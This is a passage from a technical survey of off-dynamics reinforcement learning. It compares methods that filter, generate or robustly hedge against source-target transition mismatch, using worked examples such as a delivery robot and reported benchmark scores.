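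OTDF's bound uses total variation distance, so it stays finite for any supports. Its main terms are the distance between the environments' transitions and the distances between the learned policy and the behaviour in each log, each multiplied by 2r_max/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the multiplier is 200, so a distance of 0.1 in any one term allows two returns to differ by 20, the largest difference possible. The bound also includes a constant that selection does not reduce. The bound is more useful as a reason for OTDF's second component, which keeps the policy close to actions in the target log, than as a numerical limit. BOSA accepts any action from the combined log, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that its policy can drift towards source behaviour because most of that log comes from the source.

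LoDADA's theorem is more ambitious because it makes a comparison with the target's best policy. One of its terms is 4R_max/(1−γ) × √(1−e^(−k)), where R_max is the largest return and k caps the divergence between source and target transitions after filtering. For γ = 0.9, R_max = 10 and k = 0.01, this term alone is about 40, four times the largest return.

The theorem relies on DARC's assumption that the target's best policy earns almost the same reward in the source. This assumption will usually fail if the best policy depends on a transition that the source lacks. The proof also treats the filtered source as identical to the target when it compares their best policies.

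### Scores with more and less target data

The table shows average scores per task. From left to right, they are calculated from the totals that Wen and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues (for OTDF) and Xia and colleagues report for their own tests. "No selection" means that IQL, a standard offline algorithm, learned from both logs as they were. DARA is the offline version of DARC.

| Method | A tenth of the usual target data; altered mass or joint noise (18 tasks) | About 5,000 target transitions; altered limbs or gravity (72 tasks) | 5,000 target transitions; altered gravity or friction (32 tasks) |
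|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 40.7 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| DARA | 64.2 | 23.2 | 27.7 |
| BOSA | 63.5 | 19.6 | 25.8 |
| IGDF | 71.9 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| OTDF | not tested | 33.8 | 31.5 |
| LoDADA | not tested | not tested | 37.7 |

Selection clearly helps in the first column, where IGDF's scores are 88% of the best full-data results with altered mass and 89% with joint noise. With 5,000 target transitions, IGDF does only slightly better than no selection, and BOSA does worse. The changes to the robots also differ between the columns, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference.

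OTDF and LoDADA do better with little data, but their scores are in the thirties, far below an expert's 100. Some of their advantage comes from keeping the policy near the target log's actions, since both did poorly in tests without that constraint. The averages also obscure failures, such as on a one-legged hopper with altered limbs, where OTDF scored below the unfiltered baseline in eight of nine tasks.

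PAR should be compared separately because its agent could act in the target environment. With a million source steps and 100,000 target steps, it had the best return on six of eight tasks. When a fixed log replaced the live source, it was best on 17 of 24. Its largest success was on a half-cheetah without thighs, where it returned 10,517, against 2,740 for the next-best method. On a hopper with an enlarged head, it returned 1,450, less than half the 3,060 achieved by a method that selects source data by value.

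### The value of the excluded routes

Let π* be the target's best policy, π_C the best policy that takes only covered actions, and π_R the covered policy that training selects. Then

J_tar(π*) − J_tar(π_R) = [ J_tar(π*) − J_tar(π_C) ] + [ J_tar(π_C) − J_tar(π_R) ].

The first bracket equals the extra return available from routes that the rule excludes, and no amount of source data reduces it. The second is at most 2ε and shrinks as the agent learns the shared probabilities better.

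For example, a delivery robot at a junction chooses between a long and a short corridor, with γ = 0.9. In both environments, the long corridor leads in one step to a bay that gives a reward of 0.6 per step forever, for a return of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The short corridor has a door. In the source the door is always shut, and a robot that goes that way waits outside forever and gets no reward. In the target the door is always open and leads to a bay that gives a reward of 1 per step, for a return of 9. Passing through the door is an unseen transition, so the restricted robot takes the long corridor, and its return is 3.6 lower than the 9 it could have had, a loss of two fifths.

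Now suppose the target's door is open with probability p when the robot arrives, and otherwise stays shut for good. The short corridor then has an expected return of 9p, so restricting the robot loses 9p − 5.4 if p is above 0.6 and nothing if p is lower. At p = 0.5, the restricted robot earns 0.9 more on average than one that tries the door.

A strict rule can sacrifice a lot of return even when an unseen transition hardly ever happens. In the version of the three-state example with a safe action, the risky action returns 9(1−δ) and the safe one returns 7.2. The rule forbids the risky action for every δ above zero. This lowers the return by 0.9 at δ = 0.1 and by 1.8 at δ = 10⁻⁹, where the risky action would return almost 9.

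Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *MOBODY* that methods that filter source data or penalise its rewards often fail when the best trajectories lie outside the regions where the environments agree. The objection is right about any route that is missing from both logs. It is less damaging if the target log contains the route, because IGDF, OTDF and LoDADA filter only source data, and BOSA tests all data against a model of the target. If the earlier target robot sometimes went through the open door, the new one can still learn from those transitions that the short corridor is worth taking. If the earlier robot always took the long corridor, the new one can't learn this from the target log, and OTDF and LoDADA would also discourage it from trying the door.

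Defenders of restriction can reply that a guaranteed return is sometimes better than a higher one that isn't guaranteed. An engineer who doesn't know p knows that the long corridor returns 5.4, while the short one could return anything from 0 to 9. The 5.4 is an easy choice if a stranded robot would block a hospital corridor, but giving up a possible 3.6 every time is harder to defend if a failed delivery does little harm and the robot can try again tomorrow.

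That reply is strongest when the engineer knows where the environments overlap, as in the corridor example. The algorithms have to estimate the overlap, and they keep many source transitions that match only approximately. Experiments with these algorithms report average scores, which don't test whether a policy stays above a guaranteed minimum. Xia and colleagues also warn that LoDADA may do worse when the overlap is very small or the target log is very sparse, which are the cases where an engineer would most want the guarantee.

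## The view that missing transitions should be generated

A policy that avoids the missing transitions also gives up any reward they lead to. Supporters of generation argue that even a small target log often contains some of these transitions, and that a model can turn a few real examples into many synthetic ones. Suppose an earlier delivery robot went through the open door five times. Five runs are too few to train a policy, but the source log contains thousands of runs along the same corridors, and the wheels and motors work the same way in both environments. A model that combines the two logs could produce thousands of runs through the door, each from a slightly different position and speed. A policy trained on these runs with an ordinary learning algorithm could earn 9, compared with 5.4 for the restricted robot.

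In principle, the bounds support generating missing transitions. The total variation bound applies to any training environment, including a generated one, so a perfect generator would eliminate the gap however little the source covers. Even a rough generator can help. In the three-state example at δ = 0.1, 100 target visits to "start" give an estimate of δ with a standard error of 0.03. The return predicted from that estimate is typically off by about 0.27, compared with 0.9 for the source's prediction.

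Counting visits works only when there are few states. A robot almost never visits the same state twice, so a generator has to generalise from the transitions it has.

### Skewing source data towards the target

Le Pham Van and colleagues designed their algorithm, DADS, for an agent that can act in both environments but takes only one step in the target for every ten in the source. At each update, DADS draws a batch of past transitions from each environment. It begins by making the source batch resemble the target.

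For each state and action, this step (called skewing) looks for the transition probabilities P with the smallest divergence KL(P ‖ P_tar), subject to KL(P ‖ P_src) ≤ ε. The limit ε preserves some of the source's variety. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the limit, setting the derivative to zero gives

(1+μ) log P = log P_tar + μ log P_src + a constant,

and therefore

P*(s′ | s, a) ∝ P_tar(s′ | s, a)^(1/(1+μ)) × P_src(s′ | s, a)^(μ/(1+μ)).

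The exponents add up to 1, so P* is a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions, rescaled to sum to 1. DADS uses μ = 1, which weights them equally. If "bad" has probability 0.01 in the source and 0.1 in the target, skewing raises its source probability to 0.032.

But a geometric mean is zero whenever either factor is zero, so if the source never moves to "bad", P* never does either, for any μ above zero. In the original three-state example at δ = 0.1, P* gives "good" a probability of 1, as the source does, so skewing changes nothing. At δ = 1, the two environments have no outcome in common after "start", and the formula gives zero everywhere. Skewing can therefore remove transitions that occur only in the source, but it can't add any that the source lacks.

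Setting μ to zero doesn't help, because although the formula then returns P_tar itself, DADS can only sample transitions that the source has already produced. It picks each one with probability proportional to (P_tar/P_src)^(1/(1+μ)), which it estimates with a pair of classifiers, as DARC does. Le Pham Van and colleagues acknowledge that sampling is limited to source transitions and rely on the next step to extend the support.

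### Extending support with MixUp

MixUp is a technique from supervised learning that trains a model on weighted averages of pairs of examples. DADS applies it to a source transition and a target transition, averaging the state, action, reward and next state:

(s, a, r, s′)_mix = λ (s, a, r, s′)_src + (1−λ) (s, a, r, s′)_tar.

DADS draws the mixing weight λ from a Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution. About two thirds of the draws are within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so most mixtures closely resemble one of the two original transitions. If either transition ends an episode, DADS uses the target transition unchanged, because an episode cannot partly end.

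Ideally, the two transitions would share the same state and action and differ only in what happened next. No such pairs exist when states are continuous, and Le Pham Van and colleagues point out that even the nearest match can be far away. They therefore mix randomly chosen pairs, and warn that some of the resulting transitions may be impossible in the target.

Averaging is safe if the next state is a linear function of the state and action and the environments agree. Contact makes the function nonlinear. Suppose a robot commands its foot to move down by 1 centimetre. A foot 2 centimetres above a hard floor ends up at 1 centimetre, and a foot already on the floor stays at 0. The midpoint of these transitions has the foot starting at 1 centimetre and stopping at half a centimetre, in mid-air, when it would really reach the floor. Skewing wouldn't prevent this, since both original transitions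 are ordinary in the target. Averaging positions on opposite sides of a wall can also give a position inside it.

Even physically possible mixtures can occur at the wrong frequency. Suppose value falls steadily from 10 to 0 along a line from "good" to "bad", and DADS mixes only transitions from "start". At δ = 0.1, the average next-state value is 9 in the target and 10 in the source. The mixtures average 9.5 because λ averages one half. DADS trains on equal numbers of mixtures and skewed source transitions, so its training data average 9.75 and its estimated return is 8.8. The true target return is 8.1 and the source return is 9, so DADS removes only a quarter of the error.

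To compensate, DADS finally applies DARC's reward correction, using a second pair of classifiers that compare the modified source data with the target data. If these classifiers identify a mixture as a transition that would not occur in the target, the agent receives a lower reward for it. But as in DARC, the correction does not depend on how harmful a transition would be.

### How DADS performed

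Le Pham Van and colleagues tested DADS on simulated ant, half-cheetah, hopper and walker robots. After every step, they added random noise to the robot's positions and velocities, drawn from one distribution in the source and another in the target. They shifted the target's noise by different amounts to create "large", "medium" and "small" overlap, and ran every method with the same five random seeds.

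More transitions are missing than the labels suggest. In the hopper, the source's position noise lies between −0.01 and 0.01. In the large-overlap setting, the target's noise lies between −0.005 and 0.015, so it falls within the source's range 75% of the time. But the hopper has six position coordinates with independent noise, and a transition is possible in the source only if all six fall within range, which has a probability of 0.75⁶, or about 18%. The hopper's velocity noise is normally distributed in both environments, so it doesn't make any target transition impossible in the source. For the walker and the half-cheetah, the source limits the noise on all 18 coordinates.

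| Overlap | Hopper, one position coordinate | Hopper, all six | Walker and half-cheetah, one coordinate | Walker and half-cheetah, all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 75% | 18% | 89% | 13% |
| Medium | 50% | 1.6% | 50% | 0.0004% |
| Small | 25% | 0.02% | 11% | less than 10⁻¹⁵% |

The unseen mass for the hopper is therefore about 82% at every step with "large" overlap and 99.98% with "small" overlap.

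In another respect, the test is easy. The target behaves like the source with a small, steady push added, and for the hopper no single push shifts a position by more than 0.025. The average of two such pushes is also a plausible push, so the task suits MixUp unusually well. The test would be much harder if the floor gave way.

With a million source steps and 100,000 target steps, DADS eventually matched an agent trained for a million steps in the target alone, and outperformed it on six of the twelve tasks. DARC and plain importance weighting got much worse as the overlap shrank, and DADS beat both on most tasks. It also beat fine-tuning, which trains in the source and then for 100,000 steps in the target, on nine tasks. On the other three, all with the half-cheetah, fine-tuning matched DADS when the overlap was large or medium and beat it when the overlap was small. Le Pham Van and colleagues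 suggest that this is because half-cheetah episodes never end early, so a policy from the source can keep running while it adapts.

The ablation results are consistent with the algebra. Removing MixUp reduced performance most with medium and small overlap, where skewing has little shared support to use. Removing skewing lowered the returns and made them unstable. The best values of μ were between two thirds and 1. At μ = 0, performance fell considerably, apparently because the selected source transitions became too uniform.

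### Learning a model of the target

When the agent cannot act in either the source or the target environment, it must learn from a fixed log of each. MOBODY, by Guo and colleagues, uses both logs to train a model of the target's transitions, then trains the policy on rollouts from that model. A typical target log has 5,000 transitions, too few to train a good model alone. The source log has a million, so a model trained on the pooled logs mostly learns the source's transitions.

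MOBODY's solution is based on the observation that a robot can often reach the same next state in both environments by taking different actions. For example, a robot in low gravity needs less force to make the same jump. The model therefore shares its understanding of states and movement between the environments but interprets actions separately. One network, φ_E, turns the state into a list of numbers z. A second network, ψ, which has a separate version for each environment, turns the action into an adjustment to that list. A third, φ_T, turns the adjusted list into a predicted next state:

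ŝ′ = φ_T( z + ψ(z, a) ), where z = φ_E(s).

The model learns φ_E and φ_T from both logs, so it has to learn only the target's version of ψ from the target log alone. During training, the model must also return the current state when the adjustment is zero, which keeps the lists of numbers informative.

The policy then starts from logged states and takes steps in the model. MOBODY trains seven copies of the model and lowers the reward wherever their predictions disagree. The agent learns from these synthetic transitions, the target log and the source log. MOBODY corrects the source log's rewards as DARA does. Guo and colleagues note that this correction can become ill-defined when the supports barely overlap, so the problem MOBODY is meant to solve still partly affects it.

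The premise about actions is also a coverage assumption, though of a different kind. It holds when a joint has weakened, but no action can make a foot sink into a rigid floor. If the target contains sand, φ_T has to learn about sunken feet from the target log alone. GARAT, an older method, depends more directly on the same premise because it alters the agent's actions to make the source imitate the target. It performed poorly on all of DADS's tasks, which Le Pham Van and colleagues attribute to target outcomes that no source action could reproduce.

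Guo and colleagues tested MOBODY on 32 tasks in which they multiplied gravity or friction by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5. Its average score was 44.6, where an expert scores 100. The best competitor, a reward-correction method called REAG, averaged 30.8, and IQL trained on both logs averaged 28.2. On another 40 tasks with altered joints, limbs or robot hands, MOBODY was best on 29.

MOBODY's ablations on the walker show that the design of the model matters. The method averaged 50.8 over eight tasks, but only 34.0 when an ordinary model trained on the target log replaced its own. Removing the requirement to return the current state lowered the average to 33.5. The improvement in accuracy was more modest in a separate test on four tasks, where the average squared error of the predicted states was 1.63 for MOBODY, 1.84 for a simpler model trained on both logs and 2.23 for one trained on the target log.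 On one of those tasks, the simpler model trained on both logs was slightly more accurate than MOBODY.

MOBODY did badly on some tasks. On the half-cheetah with halved friction, it scored 70, while a method called SRPO scored 109. SRPO assumes that good policies visit similar states in both environments. It works very well when that is true, but it averaged only 20 over all 32 tasks. On the hopper with gravity or friction multiplied by five, every method scored below 10.

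### Expanding the target's coverage

Kim and colleagues worry that a generator trained on a small target log will keep producing transitions close to that log. Their method, Target-aligned Coverage Expansion (TCE), takes states from the source but learns what happens next only from the target.

It uses two score networks. A score network learns which way to nudge a noisy sample to make it look more like real data, and many small nudges turn pure noise into a new sample. The coverage network generates states. It trains on the target's states plus the fraction η of the source's states nearest to the target log. The transition network, trained on the target log alone, then generates a next state for each of these states. A third model, also trained only on the target log, infers the action that would have led from one state to the other. A reward model, trained on both logs, completes the synthetic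 transition.

η is the coverage coefficient. The mixture coefficient λ (unrelated to the λ in MixUp) is the fraction of the added data that consists of real source transitions. TCE(Gen) sets λ to zero and adds only generated transitions, while TCE(Mix) uses some of each.

The theorem behind TCE bounds the difference between the return in this mixture and the return in the target:

J_mix(π) − J_tar(π) ≤ 2γ r_max/(1−γ)² × ( λ E[ TV(P_src, P_tar) ] + (1−λ) E[ TV(P̂_tar, P_tar) ] ).

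Here P̂_tar is the generator's estimate of the target, and both averages are over the policy's visits in the mixture. The first term, the dynamics gap, comes from using real source transitions. The second term, the generation error, comes from using synthetic ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that a learner should keep source transitions when the environments are similar and generate transitions when they are not.

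The theorem offers less guidance on how much to mix. If the two averages stay fixed, the bound is linear in λ, so the best choice is always 0 or 1. The theorem offers even less guidance on η, because coverage enters the bound only through the generation error, which is smallest when η is zero. Wider coverage is meant to help find a better policy, but the bound only limits how far a given policy's return can fall short of its prediction.

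Total variation is also a poor measure in these deterministic simulators, because a slightly wrong prediction counts the same as a completely wrong one. The theorem's second version compares expected target values, so it can give the two errors different sizes. Kim and colleagues use that version in their measurements, with a value function trained on extra target data.

The table shows average scores with at most 5,000 target transitions per task, calculated from the totals that Kim and colleagues report. For TCE(Mix), they tried three values of λ and reported the best result for each setting.

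| Change in the target | IQL on both logs | MOBODY | OTDF | TCE(Gen) | TCE(Mix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered body parts (36 tasks) | 22.2 | 27.4 | 35.4 | 57.4 | 48.1 |
| Restricted joints (36 tasks) | 33.1 | 41.4 | 43.0 | 57.3 | 51.9 |
| Halved gravity (36 tasks) | 22.9 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 35.3 | 40.9 |
| Robot hand, altered fingers or joints (8 tasks) | 27.3 | 44.7 | 53.7 | 64.2 | 49.0 |

TCE outperformed OTDF, the best selection method, on all four kinds of change. DmC, a 2025 method that uses a diffusion model to generate extra source data, came closer to TCE. It averaged 52.8 with restricted joints and beat TCE(Gen) on six of the nine walker tasks.

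Another half-cheetah test supports the advice about when to generate transitions. With gravity at 0.9 times its normal strength, TCE(Mix) scored 49 and TCE(Gen) scored 42. At four times normal gravity, TCE(Mix) scored 22 and TCE(Gen) scored 38, while no other method scored above about 2.

Wider coverage contributed much less than the overall scores suggest. On the tasks with altered body parts, Kim and colleagues measured how accuracy and performance changed with η. The value error is the average difference in expected target value between generated and true next states.

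| Coverage η | Error in next state | Value error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 1.47 | 54.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 2.56 | 55.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.029 | 3.01 | 57.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 3.71 | 52.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.052 | 3.85 | 50.9 |

With η at zero, the generator uses no source states but still scores 54.6, far above OTDF's 35.4. Adding the nearest fifth of the source states raises the score by 2.8 points, but adding most of them gives a worse result than adding none. The order of generation matters more. When the network generates the action, reward and next state together, the score falls to 46.5 and the value error rises to 8.2.

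### Generating whole paths

MOBODY's model predicts one step at a time, so a small error in one prediction becomes part of the input to the next. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDGE, which is meant to avoid this build-up by generating a whole path at once. CEDGE trains a diffusion model on source paths. The model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a realistic path remains.

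To adapt the paths to the target, CEDGE steers each step with an "energy", which is low for paths that the target is more likely to produce than the source and for paths with high rewards. It also offsets the action habits of whoever collected the source log. In theory, the guided distribution is

p(path) ∝ q_src(path) × exp(−energy).

This applies the same skewing to whole paths. A path with probability zero in the source keeps probability zero, whatever its energy. In practice, a diffusion model spreads some probability over paths that resemble its training data, and the energy can push samples towards those paths. Any new transitions therefore come from the network's smoothness, which the formula does not describe.

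On MOBODY's 32 gravity and friction tasks, CEDGE averaged 47.0, compared with MOBODY's 44.6. CEDGE got this score by adding generated paths to the target log and training an ordinary IQL policy on the combined data. When Yang and colleagues had the agent follow the generated paths directly, the average was 28.4, about the same as IQL trained on both logs. Reusing the diffusion model also saves time. On one walker task, the full procedure took about 9.1 hours, but adapting an existing model to the new target took 4.8.

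Yang and colleagues also trained IQL on the target log alone for 16 of these tasks, a comparison that MOBODY's main results don't include. The averages below combine their scores with MOBODY's on the same tasks.

| Training data | Average score, half-cheetah and walker (16 tasks) |
|---|---|
| Source log | 25.6 |
| Source and target logs | 34.3 |
| Target log | 46.0 |
| Target log and CEDGE's generated paths | 51.7 |
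| MOBODY | 51.8 |

Most of the improvement over using both logs comes from leaving out the source data. Generating transitions adds about six more points. Training on the target log alone beat MOBODY on five of the eight tasks with the most extreme changes, where gravity or friction was multiplied by 0.1 or 5. On the walker with a tenth of the usual friction, for instance, it scored 53 and MOBODY scored 28.

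In contrast, on the half-cheetah with halved gravity, CEDGE scored 2.5 and the target log alone scored 1.5, although the unmodified source log scored 45.0. TCE(Gen) also failed on this change, averaging 5.6 over nine half-cheetah tasks, while IQL on both logs averaged 33.5. TCE(Mix) recovered to 33.0, but only by using real source transitions for 90% of its added data, so generation brought no benefit. Kim and colleagues say that the target logs for the half-cheetah and walker under altered gravity are often of lower quality or cover a narrower range. MOBODY scored 47 on this change in its own tests, probably because it never discards the source log.

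### Model error in place of unseen mass

Generated transitions give the agent training data where the source has none, but they also make the performance gap depend on the generator's errors. These errors are hardest to control where there are no target data, which is often where the generator is meant to help. In TCE's tests, the value error doubled when the generator was extended to the nearest fifth of the source's states. Kim and colleagues could measure this because they had the target simulator, but an engineer with only a target log would have to choose η without seeing the errors. Kim and colleagues also say that TCE does not yet handle cases where the source and target visit largely different states.

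DADS is better protected against false transitions because its agent keeps acting in the target. If the policy starts to exploit a false transition, the agent's next steps in the target will lead to the same place and supply the data to correct the error. The other methods work from fixed logs, so they never receive this correction.

MOBODY's penalty for disagreement among its seven models is a partial substitute. Models tend to disagree when they have little data, but this isn't guaranteed. If the target log contains no sand, all seven may confidently predict that the foot will stop at the surface, because it did in every training example. If the target log never records a move from "start" to "bad", nothing in the data would lead a generator to produce one. The generated environment then has the same unseen mass as the source, and the synthetic data only make the mistake look better supported.

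This suggests that generation works best when a change affects every step in a similar way. Gravity acts on the robot all the time, so each target transition provides information about all the others. A patch of sand or a new wall affects only the transitions that touch it, and data logged elsewhere provides no information about them. The published tests of DADS, MOBODY, TCE and CEDGE nearly all use changes that affect every step, such as different gravity, friction, limbs, joints or noise. ODRL's mazes, where the layout changes in particular places, would be a harder test.

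Errors also do more harm when a learning algorithm uses the generated transitions to choose actions, because it favors actions whose returns are overestimated. Suppose the delivery robot's door is open half the time, and the target log contains two attempts to go through. There is a one in four chance that both succeeded. In that case, a generator trained on the log would produce a door that is always open, and nothing in the log would make its seven copies disagree. The estimated return from the short corridor would be 9, so the robot would take it, but it would earn 4.5 on average, less than the 5.4 available from the long one. If both attempts had failed, the generator would have been just as wrong, but the robot would have taken the long corridor and lost nothing.

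## The view that the agent should prepare for the worst case

A generator gives the agent one environment to train in, and the agent performs worse if that environment is wrong. Supporters of robust training instead prepare the agent for many possible targets at once. The designer defines a set of environments around the source and scores each policy by its lowest expected return in the set. The agent uses the policy with the highest score. If the true target is in the set, the policy's expected return there is at least its score.

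This guarantee needs neither full support nor target data, because the designer can include environments with transitions that never occur in the source. But the designer has to decide how bad those environments can be, and the agent may have to act well in states it has never seen.

### The robust Markov decision process

A robust Markov decision process adds an uncertainty set U(s, a) to the ordinary model. The set lists the distributions over next states that the designer considers possible after state s and action a. The robust value of a policy is its expected discounted reward when an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks the worst distributions from these sets. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

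V_rob(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of E[ V_rob(s′) ] ], where a is drawn from π and s′ from P.

The only change from the ordinary equation is the minimum. It can go inside the equation because nature chooses separately for every state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the model as a kind of two-player game and shows that rectangularity lets standard algorithms compute the best policy efficiently.

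A common choice for U(s, a) is a total variation ball, which contains every distribution within distance ρ of the source's. Nature's best move is then to take probability ρ away from the most valuable next states and give it to the least valuable state anywhere. In symbols, the worst average is

max over η of { η − E[ (η − V(s′))₊ ] − ρ × (η − min V)₊ }, with s′ drawn from P_src,

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. States outside the source's support enter this formula only through min V, the lowest value of any state.

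In the three-state example with ρ = 0.1, the worst case is that the agent moves to "bad" with probability 0.1 from "start" and at every later step from "good". The robust value of "good" is therefore 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 5.26, and that of "start" is 0.81 × 5.26 ≈ 4.26. In the actual target with δ = 0.1, the agent can move to "bad" only from "start", so its return is 8.1, well above the guaranteed 4.26. The guaranteed value exactly equals the source return of 9 minus Lobel and Parr's bound for a deviation of 0.1 at every step.

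### Which sets contain a missing transition

Some uncertainty sets exclude any transition that the source lacks. A KL ball, for example, contains the distributions P with KL(P ‖ P_src) below some radius. This divergence is infinite if P gives any probability to a transition that has zero probability under P_src, so no finite radius allows such a transition. The same is true of the chi-squared divergence, which divides the squared difference in probabilities by P_src. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes sets based on these divergences, which require the source to cover every distribution in the set, from sets based on total variation or Wasserstein distance, which do not.

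At "start", the source always moves to "good". The table shows what nature can do there if "good" is worth 10 and "bad" is worth 0.

| Set around the source | Can nature move the agent to "bad"? | Worst average value of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | yes | 9 |
| Total variation, restricted to the source's support | no | 10 |
| KL, any finite radius | no | 10 |
| Chi-squared, any finite radius | no | 10 |

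The source has only one outcome at "start", so each of the last three sets contains only the source. In a deterministic simulator this happens at every state, so robust training with a KL ball is the same as ordinary training.

The second row matters because earlier theory used it. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024, revised July 2026), Lu, Zhong and colleagues point out that previous work on learning with total variation balls defined the distance through a general family of divergences. That definition implicitly assumed that the source covers the target, but the results hold without this assumption. To show this, Lu and colleagues mix a little uniform noise into the source so that every next state is possible, apply the old formula, and prove that it still holds as the noise shrinks to zero.

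Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, prefer KL and chi-squared sets, and argue that these avoid the problem of states that matter in deployment but seldom appear in training. Their algorithms learn without extra assumptions about the environment. But the sets avoid the problem by excluding the targets that cause it, so they give no guarantee to an engineer who expects missing transitions. The KL version may also need many samples. Its upper bound on the number of samples contains a factor of exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps in an episode, and this factor is already about 66 million at H = 3. Their lower bound has no such factor, so the number of samples actually needed could be far smaller.

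### The curse of support shift

A total variation ball includes missing transitions, and Lu and colleagues prove that this can make the best robust policy impossible to learn, a problem they call the curse of support shift. In their setting, the agent can explore the source environment indefinitely but must always begin from the usual starting state.

The example has two states, two actions and three steps. The agent receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for each step in the "good" state and 0 for each step in the "bad" state. It starts in "good", and in the source environment it always stays there. From "bad", one action leads back to "good" with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q. The environment has two versions, which differ only in which action has probability p.

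Take ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, and work backwards:

- At the last step, "good" is worth 1 and "bad" is worth 0.
- At the second step, "good" is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. "Bad" is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with the better action and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 with the worse one, because nature also lowers the chance of escape by ρ.
- At the first step, the robust value is 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79 if the agent would choose the better action in "bad", and 2.75 if it would choose the worse one.

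The wrong choice loses 0.04 per episode, or ρ(p − q) in general. The agent can't learn the right choice from source experience, because every episode consists of three visits to "good" in both versions. Whatever rule it uses to guess, its expected loss is at least ρ(p − q)/2 = 0.02 per episode in one of the two versions, no matter how much source data it has.

Researchers measure such losses by the regret, which here is the total shortfall in robust value over K episodes. A good learning algorithm's regret grows more slowly than K, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. In this example the regret is at least 0.02K. Lu and colleagues join H copies of the example into a longer episode and obtain a lower bound of order ρHK. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) proves that the same obstacle arises when several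 agents learn together.

This result doesn't apply if the learner can query a simulator at any state. Queries at "good" would still never show a slip, but the designer has already allowed for one by choosing ρ. The agent still needs to learn how to act after slipping, which it can do by querying "bad". Twenty trials of each action there would identify the better one more than 99% of the time. A fixed log that covers "bad" well would also work. This is a reason to start some training episodes in states that the agent would not normally reach, such as with the robot already lying on the floor. Doing so works only if the simulator's behaviour in those states is close to the target's.

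### When the worst state is worth nothing

If the learner has to start from the usual state, it needs another assumption. Lu and colleagues assume that the lowest robust value of any state is zero and that the agent doesn't start in a state with that value. They call this the vanishing minimal value assumption. The simplest way to satisfy it is to include a fail state, which the agent can never leave and which gives no reward. Rewards can't be negative, so no state can have a value below zero.

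The fail-state assumption helps because every choice in a fail state is worth zero, so the agent no longer has to know how to act after the worst transition. In the hard example, by contrast, "bad" still had a value of 0.8 if the agent chose well.

Lu and colleagues show in their Proposition 4.2 that the robust problem then involves only next states that the source can produce:

worst average over the total variation ball = (1 − ρ) × worst average over all P with P(s′) ≤ P_src(s′)/(1 − ρ) for every s′.

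If P_src(s′) is zero, P(s′) must be zero too, so every distribution on the right side stays within the source's support. As an example of how the two sides agree, suppose the next state is worth 10, 6 or 2, with source probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and let ρ = 0.2. On the left side, nature moves 0.2 of the probability from the best outcome to a fail state worth zero, so the average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.6. On the right side, each probability can grow by a factor of at most 1.25, so nature puts 0.5 on the worst outcome, 0.375 on the middle one and 0.125 on the best. That average is 4.5, and multiplying it by 0.8 also gives 3.6.

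The assumption can also hold without a fail state. If the only way out of a zero-reward state has probability ρ or less, nature can block that exit, so the state's robust value is zero even though the agent can leave the state in the source. The minimum value doesn't have to be zero either. The formula for the worst average needs only min V, so any value would work if the designer knew it in advance and the agent's actions in that state could not change it.

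Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues' algorithm, OPROVI-TV, can learn from the source alone. Before each episode, it estimates the source's transition probabilities from its counts so far and computes robust values from them. It adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried, follows the policy that now looks best, and records what happens. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes it needs to come within ε of the best robust value is of order

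min(H, 1/ρ) × H² × S × A / ε²,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. At ρ = 0 this is the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. With H = 100 and ρ = 0.1, it is ten times lower. Preparing for more environments takes less data because nature can send every agent to the worst state with probability ρ at each step. No state can then be worth more than 1/ρ above another, which leaves less of the future to learn about.

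### Where the assumption is plausible

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) calls the existence of fail states a mild assumption and gives the example of a robot that falls and cannot get up. Ghosh and colleagues disagree, arguing that such assumptions are hard to justify when nobody knows how the deployment environment behaves.

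Both have a point, because the answer depends on the task. A fall that ends the episode is a fail state if all rewards are non-negative. If the reward also penalizes energy use, it can be negative, and lying still may be better than walking badly. Many missing transitions are setbacks from which a good policy would recover. A legged robot that steps onto sand and sinks can keep walking if it knows how, so its choices after sinking matter, as they did in "bad" in the hard example.

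Some newer papers still assume fail states. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) does so for its guarantee with total variation balls. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) instead limits the supremal visitation ratio, which compares how often the agent visits each state in the worst-case and source environments.

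Lu and colleagues apply their theory to stock control, where the designer can build in a fail state. In each period, a shop decides how much to order. If demand exceeds stock, the shop runs up a backlog, recorded as negative stock. When the backlog passes a threshold, the shop enters the fail state and incurs the highest possible cost in every remaining period. The reward is 1 minus the cost as a fraction of that maximum, so the reward in the fail state is zero.

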